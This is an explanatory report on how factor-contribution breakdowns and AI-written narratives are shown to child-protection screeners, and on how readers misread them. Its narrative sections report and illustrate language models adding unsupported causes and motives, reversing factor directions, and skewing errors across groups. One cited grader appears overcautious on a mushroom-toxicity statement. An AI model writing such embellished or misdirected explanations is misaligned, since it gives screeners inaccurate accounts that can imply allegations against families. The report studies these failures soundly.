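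These are ratings of usefulness, so they have the same weakness as Sibyl's. The written comments are more encouraging. Participants with little experience of data questioned the model's logic in seven comments on the plain charts but only one on the others. One of the seven objected that income had too much influence on price. Readers can't challenge a factor until they understand it, so plain wording may make some people more critical of a model instead of more trusting.

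Screeners have little time to check hundreds of lines. Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring*, recommend working through "bridges", people who know both the field and how it uses models. In the Colorado project, these were social scientists. Bridges can catch most bad wordings before screeners see them, but they can't replace screeners as reviewers, because they know too much about the model to be confused in the same way.

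The same paper recommends software that is easy to change. The original Sibyl needed a specialist programmer for each change to the screen, so the researchers rebuilt it with simpler tools. An agency should ask its supplier how long it would take to reword one line, because confusing lines will probably stay if each change takes months.

### One list or two

A designer can put all the factors in one list, with the largest contributions first, or put those that raise the score beside those that lower it. In the invented case below, the average referred child has an 8% chance of removal and the model estimates 15% for this child. The model uses 51 factors, and ten of them move the estimate by at least one percentage point. This is the single list:

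| Factor | Contribution, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Under one year old | +8 |
| A parent was in foster care as a child | +3 |
| A family member has an active court case | +2 |
| Child has never been in foster care | −2 |
| Two earlier referrals (average: four) | −2 |
| No sibling has been in foster care | −1 |
| On benefits for two of the past 12 months (average: six) | −1 |
| No open child-protection case | −1 |
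| Both parents are over 25 | −1 |
| One other child in the home (average: two) | −1 |

And this is the same breakdown in two columns:

| Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|
| Under one year old: +8 | Child has never been in foster care: −2 |
| A parent was in foster care as a child: +3 | Two earlier referrals (average: four): −2 |
| A family member has an active court case: +2 | No sibling has been in foster care: −1 |
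| | On benefits for two of the past 12 months (average: six): −1 |
| | No open child-protection case: −1 |
| | Both parents are over 25: −1 |
| | One other child in the home (average: two): −1 |
| **Total shown: +13** | **Total shown: −9** |

The single list clearly shows that the child's age matters most. Age adds 8 points, more than the whole 7-point difference between this child's score and the average. A team that has already discussed how vulnerable a baby is can see that the score mostly reflects the same concern. But the overall balance is hard to see from the list, because few people will add up ten positive and negative numbers during a meeting.

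Two columns make the balance easy to see if the designer includes the totals. Without totals, the layout could mislead someone who counts lines into thinking that this child is at low risk, because seven factors lower the score and only three raise it. Some screeners in the Sibyl study do seem to have counted, since five comments gave the number of factors as a reason for trusting the score, including "Very few risk factors". Drawing all the bars to the same scale would help, because the bar for the child's age would be almost as long as the seven bars for the factors that lower the score put together.

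Giving each column the same number of factors would make every case look evenly balanced, even those that aren't.

In both layouts, the ten factors listed add up to +4, but the estimate is 7 points above the average. The other 41 factors account for the remaining 3 points. If the designer leaves them out without saying so, a reader who adds up the list gets the wrong estimate, and the size of the error depends on how many factors are listed.

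| Factors shown | Total of their contributions | Estimate a reader would work out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +13 | 21% |
| 5 | +9 | 17% |
| 10 | +4 | 12% |
| All 51 | +7 | 15% |

Showing more factors doesn't always bring their total closer to the right answer. Here the five-factor list is 2 points too high and the ten-factor list is 3 points too low. Few screeners will add up the points, but a short list will still affect their impression of the child. The three-factor list makes this child look much more at risk than the ten-factor one does.

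The remedy is a last line that totals the hidden factors, with increases and decreases shown separately, such as "41 smaller factors: +9 and −6". A net figure of "+3" would save hardly any space, and it would conceal that the hidden factors account for 15 of the 37 points of movement in the case, or about two-fifths. The team might then think the ten visible factors were nearly the whole explanation. In the two-column version, the +9 and −6 can go at the bottom of their own columns, which brings the totals to +22 and −15.

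The better layout depends on the reader's task. The single list probably suits a fraud reviewer who has to pick one record to check first. Two columns with totals seem better for screening teams, who already weigh one list of considerations against another. Zytek and colleagues added this layout because screeners asked for it, and Zytek thinks it helped them fit the explanations into their usual process. Nobody in the Sibyl project tested whether it led to better decisions. A familiar layout also makes it easier for screeners to copy the model's factors into their own list, where the child's age might then appear twice.

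Sibyl lets users switch between the two layouts. A later version, for wind turbines, has four sorting options and lets users add the numerical contributions and average values to the display. These options are useful for an analyst with a few hours to spare, but a screening team needs a good default. The order of the factors may influence decisions, so the agency should give all its teams the same default and record which default it was.

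### The "protective" label

One screener in the Sibyl study noticed a long blue bar beside a line about two parents with missing dates of birth. The bar meant the missing dates lowered the child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective," the screener wrote.

The screener was right that a gap in a database doesn't keep a child safe, but the factor's contribution to the score may still have been correct. Perhaps the agency records a parent's date of birth only after dealing with that parent, so families with missing dates tend to have little history with child protection. In that case, the factor reflects how the agency keeps its records rather than anything about the parents.

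The word "protective" made the line look worse than it was. Zytek and colleagues had labelled the two kinds of factor "risk" and "protective" because screeners used those terms in their discussions. In her thesis, Zytek defends the general approach, arguing that screeners wanted to learn about the case in front of them, in their own language, and cared less about exactly how the model worked. The later version of Sibyl keeps both labels.

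"No siblings on record" is better wording than "child has siblings: false" because it uses the screeners' language and describes the same entry in the data. Calling a factor "protective" or a "risk factor" changes the meaning, because it implies that a pattern in the records is a cause.

The label "protective" may do more harm when a factor looks sensible. A missing date of birth is odd enough to make people stop and think, but few would question "child has never been in foster care", and a team might give it the same kind of weight as a grandmother who visits every day. The opposite mistake is also possible, because, as Zewe notes, a screener who sees earlier referrals lowering a score might stop trusting a model that is working correctly.

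The headings "Raises this child's score" and "Lowers this child's score" are longer but accurate. A short note under them could read: "Compared with the average referred child. These are patterns in past records, not causes." Screeners would lose a familiar term, but they could keep "protective" for their own list, where it has the meaning they expect.

Even with better headings, the team would still see a puzzling line about dates of birth. The designer could hide it, but its bar was long, so hiding it would remove a substantial part of the explanation and conceal a real oddity in the model.

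Explaining the pattern is more honest. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested ways of doing this with a model that classifies text as positive or negative. Some words pushed the prediction in an unexpected direction. For example, "problems" made a positive classification more likely. Without help, participants judged the direction correctly half the time, no better than guessing. They did significantly better when they could see how the positive and negative labels were distributed. A child-protection tool could add that 3% of previously referred children with this gap in their records were removed, compared with 8% of all referred children (both figures invented). The screener would then know that the pattern is real, but would still have to work out whether it applies to this family.

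The agency could also remove the factor and retrain the model. This is easier if staff review the factors before developers build the model. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried a questionnaire in which people rate how well they understand each factor. They picked the ten most useful factors in each of two datasets, one on telephone customers and one on smokers, then kept the five from each that people understood best. The resulting models remained accurate. But the people who rated the factors were not the intended readers, and Rossberg and colleagues have yet to test whether the explanations help anyone.

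Removing every factor that staff find strange would be a mistake. Zytek points out that a model limited to factors people already consider meaningful can't reveal a useful pattern that nobody expected. But there is a strong case for removing the factor for missing dates of birth. If a screener looks up the two dates and enters them, the child's score will rise, even though nobody has learned anything new about the child's safety.

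## Putting the contributions into sentences

Some readers would prefer a paragraph to a list of numbers. Software can produce one by filling in fixed templates or by giving the contributions to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The language model's version will usually read better, but it may contain claims that aren't in the breakdown.

### Fixed templates

With templates, someone writes a sentence for each factor in advance, and the software fills in the factor's value and contribution. Similarly, when lenders refuse credit, they choose the main reasons from a standard list of statements, known as reason codes.

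*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) uses TreeSHAP to calculate the contributions and a fixed rule to put each factor into words. The researchers then corrected their 40 explanations with Grammarly, a grammar checker. An agency with thousands of cases would do better to correct the templates instead.

The example below uses the child from the two layouts in the previous section, whose estimated chance of removal was 15%.

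> The model estimates a 15% chance that this child will be removed from home within two years. The average for referred children is 8%. Three factors raise the estimate by 13 points in total: the child is under one year old (+8), a parent was in foster care as a child (+3), and a family member has an active court case (+2). Two factors lower it by 2 points each: the child has never been in foster care, and there are two earlier referrals, compared with an average of four. Five other factors lower it by 1 point each. The remaining 41 factors add 9 points and subtract 6.

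Writing the templates is dull, and a model with 460 factors needs at least 460 sentences. But a badly worded template is wrong in the same way every time, so staff have many chances to notice it, and one correction fixes every later case.

### The same case from a language model

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a description of the data and a table of factors, values and contributions. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of no more than eight sentences about why the model made its prediction. A similar request for the child above might produce this invented passage:

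> This baby is at raised risk, mainly because infants cannot protect themselves. One parent grew up in foster care and may be struggling to provide the stable home they never had. An active court case is adding to the pressure on the family. More encouragingly, there have been only two earlier referrals, which suggests the parents have been making an effort. Even so, the family's instability is a serious concern.

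| Phrase | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "because infants cannot protect themselves" | A cause. The breakdown shows that age adds 8 points but not why. |
| "may be struggling to provide the stable home they never had" | A cause, and a claim about the parent that no record supports. |
| "adding to the pressure on the family" | A cause. The court case may involve a relative who lives elsewhere. |
| "making an effort" | A motive. The breakdown shows nothing about what the parents were trying to do. |
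| "the family's instability is a serious concern" | Emphasis. The child's age matters most, and the model estimates an 85% chance that the child will not be removed. |

The passage also omits the estimate itself and six of the seven listed factors that lower it.

Published examples contain the same kinds of addition. In one narrative from Martens and colleagues, a student's short journey to school and extra paid classes "hint at an effort to improve academically". Another says a loan applicant lives in their own house, although the data show that the applicant rents. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) includes an explanation of a patient's liver score in which a high enzyme level is "possibly due to alcohol use". The data contained blood tests, age and sex but nothing about drinking, and a phrase like that in a child-protection file would amount to an allegation.

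Developers sometimes ask for these additions. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) told language models to suggest why each factor might have had its effect. A stricter prompt would probably produce fewer suggestions, but it may not prevent the more serious error of getting a factor's direction wrong.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested for this by reversing the direction of every contribution before giving the table to four language models. For 15% to 31% of the factors, depending on the model, the models gave the original direction instead of the reversed one in the table. With the correct tables, they had got the direction wrong about 4% of the time or less. The models seem to have replaced some claims that sounded wrong, such as past exam failures helping a student to pass, with ones that sounded right. A language model might likewise turn a correct line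 such as "Two earlier referrals: −2" into a reason for concern.

Small language models often get the directions of contributions wrong, even when the tables they are given are correct. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, such as refused loans, using the three largest contributions to each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 98.6% of the directions right, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, got 71.2%. At the best model's rate, an office that makes 80 decisions a day, as Allegheny's does, would get about three wrong directions a day if it explained three contributions per decision.

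Most of the errors made a decision look better supported than it was. When a narrative got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Some students with no failed classes were told that they had "faced challenges in the past".

The errors also affected some groups more than others. In data on employees, GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction for the most important factor for 70% of men but only 37% of women. It kept treating one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage when in these cases it was an advantage, and more of the women had that much experience. Hiding the employee's sex from the model would not have solved this, because the error came from the work history. The two most accurate models had no such accuracy gaps between groups.

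### Checking the text

A narrative should include only factors that are in the breakdown, with the right values, directions and order of importance. It should add no other information and should note anything it leaves out.

Software can do much of this checking. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a second language model to extract each factor's position, direction and value from a narrative, then compared the results with the original table. The check caught all 60 narratives that they had generated from scrambled tables. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives by hand, and the check wrongly flagged one of the 53 correct ones. The other seven contained mistakes or ambiguous wording, so writing by hand doesn't guarantee a correct narrative either.

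He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, sent the errors back to the language model for correction. They started with 100 narratives from the worst of four batches. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the checking and rewriting, the number containing errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. In a version that also suggested ways to make the text flow better, the order of the factors became less accurate on four of the five datasets, perhaps because some suggestions involved moving sentences.

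Omissions are easy to detect if the text has to include numbers. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) requires that the baseline, the contributions mentioned and a figure for everything else add up to the estimate. The template text above passes, since 8 + 13 − 9 + 3 = 15. The language model's passage fails because it has no figures to add up.

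Additions are much harder to catch. The invented passage gives the correct direction and order for every factor it mentions, so it would pass those checks despite its speculation. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues extracted the added explanations and tried to identify unreasonable ones by measuring how low a probability a language model assigned to the wording. This worked for 42 of 47 explanations that they had altered by hand, but not reliably for narratives written from reversed tables, in which the language models had made the false claims sound natural.

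A simpler option is for an agency to reject any narrative that contains an added explanation, however plausible. Software could look for added explanations, but the researchers' tests covered errors of order and direction, so nobody knows how many it would miss.

### How Explingo graded its narratives

Alexandra Zytek, who led the Sibyl project, later worked on a system that both writes narratives and grades them. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, used GPT-4o for both jobs. They graded four qualities:

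- **Accuracy:** whether the values, contributions and directions in the narrative are correct.
- **Completeness:** whether it includes every factor it was given, with its value and direction.
- **Fluency:** how closely it matches the style of a few examples written by people.
- **Conciseness:** how few words it uses for each factor, which the software calculates without a language model.

The researchers tested the accuracy and completeness grades on 50 narratives each, and both agreed with human grades 96% of the time. But the only errors in the inaccurate narratives were wrong values and wrong directions. None had an added cause or motive, so the 96% agreement doesn't show that the grader would catch one. The team had proposed a middle grade, "accurate but misleading", but dropped it because neither people nor language models could apply it consistently. Much of the invented passage would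 belong in that category.

Adding examples made the narratives more fluent but less accurate. With no examples, they scored a perfect 4 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency. With five hand-written examples, fluency rose to 3.6 and accuracy fell to 3.1. The best overall result, 3.8 for accuracy and 3.7 for fluency, came from using one hand-written example and three that the system had generated and graded itself.

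Some of the low accuracy scores were probably the grader's mistakes. It gave zero to every narrative in one set about computer files, apparently because the narratives used words such as "larger" and it had no averages to compare with. It also marked down a correct statement that a lack of smell made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. Zytek and colleagues wondered whether GPT-4o was overcautious about a dangerous subject, which would be a problem in child protection too.

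They suggest hiding any narrative with a low grade and showing the ordinary chart instead, which is a sensible safeguard whatever the grading method. They did not test whether the narratives helped anyone make a decision.

### Whether readers understand more

The strongest evidence for prose comes from Martens and colleagues, who asked 68 people without data science training about loan decisions. Each person answered some questions using a narrative and others using a standard SHAP chart.

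| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two factors affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |

The third difference could easily be due to chance. The first is large and measures understanding, not just preference. But choosing a summary is easier for someone who has just read one, and standard SHAP charts are hard for lay readers, so the result doesn't show that a narrative would beat a clearly worded list.

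In a separate survey, lay readers called the narratives convincing in 93.2% of their ratings, but they had not seen the contributions and so could not check the text against them. Data scientists who had seen the contributions found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of ratings, and one objected that the text was "postulating beyond the facts".

The evidence from Dwiyanti and colleagues is much weaker. They showed explanations of a liver-disease prediction to seven people (five laypeople and two doctors), who rated how well they understood each version on a scale from 1 to 5.

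| Version | Average rating, laypeople | Average rating, doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with general text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with text adapted to the subject and reader | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople felt that the adapted text helped, though their average rating was still only just above the middle of the scale. Nobody tested whether they had understood the prediction. A reader who accepted the remark about alcohol could have rated the text highly while believing something false about the patient.

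### Whether fluent text wins too much trust

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 320 people recruited online. Participants predicted people's incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o's predictions. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw a narrative explaining it in a neutral or persuasive style. The narratives did not make participants more accurate. People who saw neutral narratives followed the predictions more often than people who saw none. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, much of this increase seemed to come from cases where the prediction was wrong. GPT-4o explained its own predictions, so the narratives weren't based on calculated contributions.

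In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives based on SHAP contributions to forecasts of a household's electricity use. But all 2,730 judgements in their five experiments came from two language models standing in for human readers. The narratives did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. When the researchers corrupted the data behind a forecast, the language models identified the forecast as unreliable 30% of the time without a narrative and 15% with one.

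Lukassen and colleagues also argue that adding text raises confidence, whatever its content. Their results support this only weakly. In one experiment, adding a narrative to the same data made no clear difference to confidence (p = 0.62). In another, the right narrative raised confidence (p = 0.002), and a narrative about a different forecast may have done so too (p = 0.051). The study is a good reason to run the same tests with people, but it can't show how a screener would react.

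People may also skip the reasons. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) asked three industrial experts for informal feedback on explanations of recommended settings for an ore-grinding machine. The experts consistently skipped the detailed contributions and looked for the recommendation, and they preferred rounded figures. The researchers responded by putting a one-sentence summary at the top.

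Copying that design would be risky in child protection, where the score is not a recommendation. If a paragraph opens with "This baby faces a raised risk", a hurried team may read it as advice to investigate. Opening with the estimate and the average would be safer.

None of these studies tested prose on public-service staff, and no other published study seems to have done so. They also didn't compare templates with a language model's text for the same contributions. Martens and colleagues found better understanding, but this may have come from plain wording and a short selection of factors, which templates can also provide.

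Until someone makes that comparison, templates are the better choice for text that staff read while deciding a case. A language model can still save work by drafting the hundreds of template sentences, and people who know the data and the job can check them before screeners see them.

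## How readers understand and misread a breakdown

A screener can like a breakdown and feel sure of what it means but still misread it. Studies that collect only staff opinions of a breakdown won't detect this.

### Liking a breakdown and understanding it

A researcher could ask a screener several kinds of question about a breakdown line such as "Two earlier referrals (average for referred children: four): −2".

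| What the question measures | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Whether the screener likes the breakdown | Did this list help you decide? |
| Whether the screener feels they understand it | How well do you understand how the model reached this score, from 1 to 7? |
| Whether the screener can answer questions about it | Would the score be higher or lower if there had been no earlier referrals? |

In a logistic regression where each referral raises the score, the correct answer to the last question is "lower", despite the minus sign. A screener who answers "higher" has misread the line to mean that referrals make a child safer, but might still give the breakdown the highest rating on the first two questions.

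The high ratings for Sibyl's breakdown came from the first kind of question. The second kind is not much more reliable. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave reviewers of risk cases different versions of the contributions, which changed the reviewers' sense of clarity but not their accuracy.

### What Allegheny workers made of the proposed designs

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten ideas for changing the Allegheny tool with 12 call screeners and supervisors. They had sketches for seven of them. Not everyone saw every idea, so the numbers below are small.

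Two of the sketches resembled a factor breakdown. One listed the main factors behind a score beside things the tool could not take into account, and six of the eight workers who saw it thought it would help. When a worker's assessment differed sharply from the score, the other would list factors the worker might have missed. Six of seven workers found it at least somewhat helpful.

Workers wanted more than a list of factors, though. One supervisor, who suspected bias against poorer families, asked how much weight the tool gave to public assistance compared with a high income. A screener wanted to see only the unusual factors that had pushed a score up, because they had already gathered the ordinary ones. All seven workers who saw the second sketch said its value would depend on the detail. One of its sample lines mentioned a mother's fourth referral, and a screener responded, "What is in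 the report?" From a contribution of +3 for "four referrals", the screener could not tell whether all four were about the same incident or came from neighbours who keep reporting each other out of spite.

Some workers planned to use the factors in arguments. A supervisor said that even factors the tool should not be using would be worth seeing, because they could help justify disagreeing with the score. Citing factors this way could make overrides easier to review, but it could also lead staff to search the list for the weakest factor whenever they dislike a score.

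The most popular idea would let workers change what the tool counted, and all eight who saw it expected it to be useful. They wanted to leave out dead relatives, or a father's prison sentence from ten years ago if he had since turned his life around. Two screeners worried at first that they might not know enough to do this, or might do it in a biased way. Workers suggested safeguards, such as showing the supervisor both scores and requiring a written reason for each change. But the workers were reacting to a drawing, and Sibyl's similar sandbox proved less helpful than screeners had hoped.

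Six of nine workers saw some use in another idea, a display of similar past cases, but several feared it would entrench old biases. One supervisor rejected it entirely, saying, "It's not this case." Another idea was feedback on past decisions, which two workers feared managers would use to monitor them.

All five workers whom the researchers asked agreed that the tool predicts a different kind of risk from the one they assess. They considered whether a child would come to harm in the next days or months, while the tool estimates the chance of removal within two years. A worker could therefore understand every line of a breakdown and still misuse it by treating reasons for a possible removal within two years as evidence of immediate danger.

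Kawakami and colleagues did not test comprehension, but one screener's reaction shows why a test is needed. A sketch showed the uncertainty in the score as a curve around it. The screener welcomed the curve, saying it would give staff more leeway, but misread its lower end as meaning that past reports had turned out to be unfounded, which the curve did not measure.

### Testing lay readers

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people overestimate what they learn from SHAP contributions. Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people tend to think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it.

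Participants imagined lending money through a website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Red and blue shading showed which facts had raised or lowered each estimate, and pointing at a cell showed by how much. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one applicant's estimate by 7 percentage points from a baseline of 32%. The model used only seven facts about each applicant. Participants could also load more requests and invent applicants.

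Forty people did the study on a video call with a researcher, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without reasons | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the contributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
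| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. In six, participants saw a new applicant and chose which of five ranges the model's estimate would fall in. In the other two, they picked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest estimate. People who took part with a researcher got an average of 2.85 questions right, and those who took part online got 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.9 correct answers.

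The earlier stages are more informative than the final drop, since people naturally lower their rating after learning that they got five out of eight questions wrong. Seeing the contributions raised the online participants' ratings, and neither writing an explanation nor taking the test lowered them much. With a researcher present, almost half the participants lowered their rating after writing an explanation. They had also spent about ten minutes exploring the table, compared with four for those online. A screener with five minutes for the whole referral is probably more like the online group.

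The test scores show that people can study dozens of breakdowns, feel fairly well informed and still have little idea what the model would predict for the next case. They don't show that the contributions were useless or harmful, because everyone who took the test saw them. The test was also harder than a screener's task, because screeners have to understand one child's score but never need to predict the model's output for another child.

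In another experiment, reported in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) had 80 people advise a fictional customer, Marianne, about her car insurance quote. The screen showed each factor on a card with its SHAP contribution to the price. Participants could look at the screen while they answered 22 questions with "true", "false" or "I don't know". Some questions asked whether a factor affected Marianne's price, and others whether it raised or lowered it. A third set of questions tested whether participants knew that the explanation was specific to Marianne, with statements such as "Feature X would probably have a different impact on the prediction for another person".

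The researchers compared four versions of the screen. One had only the cards. Another added an introduction to how the model works, a sentence from an insurance expert on why each factor can matter, and a card explaining that the model did not use gender. A third let people sort the cards and see the price for other values, such as a different car. The fourth had both sets of additions.

| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 |
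|---|---|---|
| Cards only | 14.4 | 3.7 |
| With context | 15.9 | 4.6 |
| With sorting and examples | 14.3 | 4.3 |
| With both | 15.1 | 4.8 |

People were most satisfied with the version that combined context, sorting and examples, but they understood the version with context alone slightly better. Across all four versions, context raised satisfaction (p = 0.0003) and added about one correct answer, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.06). Sorting and examples also raised satisfaction (p = 0.03) but showed no sign of improving understanding. An agency that tested these screens only with a satisfaction survey would have added sorting and examples without learning whether they helped people understand the breakdown.

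With the cards alone, participants answered about a third of the questions incorrectly or didn't know the answer, even though they could look at the cards. Bove and colleagues report only total scores, so it isn't clear which kind of question was hardest.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for models that predict disease risk. One was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. Unlike a factor breakdown, the chart did not explain a particular patient's risk or show whether a measurement raised or lowered it.

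For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could use the explanation to judge one statement, such as whether glucose was the most important factor, but not the other, such as whether increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk. With the bar chart, 68% of participants judged the first kind correctly. Participants did much worse on the second kind, and those who wrongly thought they could infer the answer from the chart were more confident than those who realised they couldn't. Across all four explanations, "cannot infer" was the right answer for four of the eight statements, but participants chose it only about twice.

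People may expect every quiz question to have an answer, which would exaggerate this effect. The mistake about direction is also less likely with a factor breakdown, because the breakdown shows a plus or minus sign. But people who understood the stated information well were no better at noticing what was missing. An agency that checks only whether staff can read the lines correctly won't find out what else they infer from them.

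A warning under the chart may not be enough. Xuan and colleagues point out that an explanation leaves out too many things to list, and suggest pairing explanations that fill each other's gaps. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) develops this idea but cautions that interactive information without a clear structure may confuse people.

### Five common misreadings

Bove (2023) notes in a doctoral thesis that people can draw wrong conclusions even from consistent explanations. The table gives five examples, using the invented child from the earlier layouts, whose estimate was 15% compared with an average of 8%.

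| Misreading | What a screener might conclude | What the breakdown supports |
|---|---|---|
| A contribution is a cause | "If the court case ends, the child will be safer" | An active court case raised the estimate by 2 points |
| The ranking applies to every case | "Age is always the main factor" | Age is the largest factor for this child |
| More factors make a stronger case | "Seven factors lower the score and three raise it, so the risk is low" | The three add 13 points and the seven subtract 9 |
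| Anything not listed is irrelevant | "The father's drug use isn't listed, so it doesn't matter" | The model may have no record of it, or it may be one of the 41 smaller factors |
| A risk-decreasing factor makes a child safe | "Never having been in foster care protects this child" | Having no foster care history lowered the estimate by 2 points |

The evidence is strongest for the mistake about ranking. Six of the participants in the study by Chromik and colleagues thought aloud as they worked. They looked for rules that always applied, and often held on to ones based on one or two applicants. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another factor, such as gender, had also affected the result. Some assumed that if having two dependants raised the risk, having more must raise it further, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The low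 test scores fit these comments. In a child-protection office, a team that saw age at the top of three breakdowns might start to discount every high score for a baby as due only to age.

There is some indirect evidence that people treat unlisted factors as irrelevant. One of the charts used by Xuan and colleagues showed how a prediction would change with two measurements, which the researchers had picked at random from those the model used. Participants tended to assume that these two were the most important. That assumption would be safe for a breakdown that lists the largest factors the model used. But screeners would be wrong to assume that the listed factors also matter more than everything else they know about the family, including a bruise that the model had no information about. Nobody in the study had outside information of this kind, so it can't show how often screeners would make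 this error.

The best evidence here that readers think more factors make a stronger case is the handful of Sibyl comments that mentioned the number of factors. The people who wrote them may also have looked at the size of the bars. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same total, split into three factors for one group and eight for the other.

The evidence that people confuse a lower score with safety is also anecdotal. The Sibyl screener who questioned the "protective" label had noticed the problem. An Allegheny worker made a related complaint about risk-increasing factors, telling Kawakami and colleagues that a parent's use of mental-health services "shouldn't necessarily be a negative" if the parent was keeping up with treatment. The worker was thinking about what being in treatment implies about a parent rather than how it relates to removal in past records. Both workers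 read the direction of a factor as a judgement on the family.

Readers could plausibly mistake a factor's contribution to a score for a cause of the outcome, but none of these three experiments with lay participants tested this. They asked about changes in a model's prediction, not in a person's health or finances. In their comments on the sandbox, Sibyl's screeners did predict the mistake. Researchers could measure it by asking readers whether the child would be safer if the court case ended tomorrow, and counting how many realised that they couldn't tell from the breakdown.

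Chromik notes in *Making SHAP Rap* that even machine-learning experts have difficulty interpreting charts of each factor's contribution.

### Whether the order of factors matters

A hurried screener may give the first line of a breakdown more weight than it would get further down. This is plausible, but the evidence here does not establish it. Chromik and colleagues cite research on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first piece of information, in people who use decision software. But their participants could sort the table as they liked, as could some of those in the insurance study, and neither team compared one fixed order of factors with another.

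If readers do give extra weight to the factors listed first, this would often do little harm, because most breakdowns start with the largest contribution, which deserves the most weight. It would matter more when two factors are almost equal. A team might spend its limited time on a factor worth +4.1 and ignore one worth +4.0, even though rerunning the software could swap them. It would also matter if the designer listed every factor that raises the risk before any that lowers it, since a reader who stopped halfway would see only reasons for concern.

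Workers in Allegheny County have already gathered the facts and formed a first view by the time they run the tool. That view may affect how they read the breakdown more than the order of its lines does.

### Advice that matches the reader's own judgement

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested how much difference a first view makes to Dutch police officers. They sent a survey to about 400 officers and analysed answers from 124, who completed 294 scenarios between them. In each scenario, someone had just committed a burglary, an ATM robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose between two places from which to help seal off the area. A mock AI system recommended one of them.

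The researchers had asked other officers in advance which place police would normally choose. For the ATM robbery, they named the one near the highway, because robbers usually escape in fast cars. The system randomly recommended either that place or the other one. About half the time, it also gave a one- or two-sentence explanation, such as that robbers often flee by the highway. These explanations were not factor breakdowns, because they didn't list contributions.

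Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation went against usual police judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation matched usual police judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted matching recommendations about 0.4 points more (p = 0.003). Explanations made no clear difference (p = 0.33). Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it.

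In the study by Selten and colleagues, officers' trust in AI recommendations was above the middle of the scale even when the recommendations were unexplained and went against usual judgement. The paper's conclusion that officers trust AI only when it confirms what they already think is therefore too strong. Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.13 to a gain of 0.40, which would be as large as the effect of a recommendation matching usual judgement. The study gives no good reason to expect an explanation to change an officer's mind, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

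More recent work with police had similar results. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime prediction system on retired officers and members of the public. The combined version raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions. No version helped either group to trust the system only when trust was warranted. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes the goal as neither stubbornly rejecting an AI system's recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

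### When it is reasonable to set a score aside

Selten and colleagues call the officers' behaviour confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that supports an existing view. But a rational officer would also trust matching advice more. Suppose exactly one of the two places is right, the officer and the system each pick it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so when they agree, they are right 49 times out of 58, or 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the officer should trust the system's advice much less.

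| How often the system is right overall | How often it is right when it agrees with the officer | How often it is right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 79% |

As the second row shows, an officer who is right 70% of the time should usually follow a system that is right 90% of the time when they disagree with it. The officers in the experiment had no experience of the mock system's accuracy, and the researchers measured trust and choices but not whether the choices were correct. The results therefore can't show whether the officers were biased or sensible.

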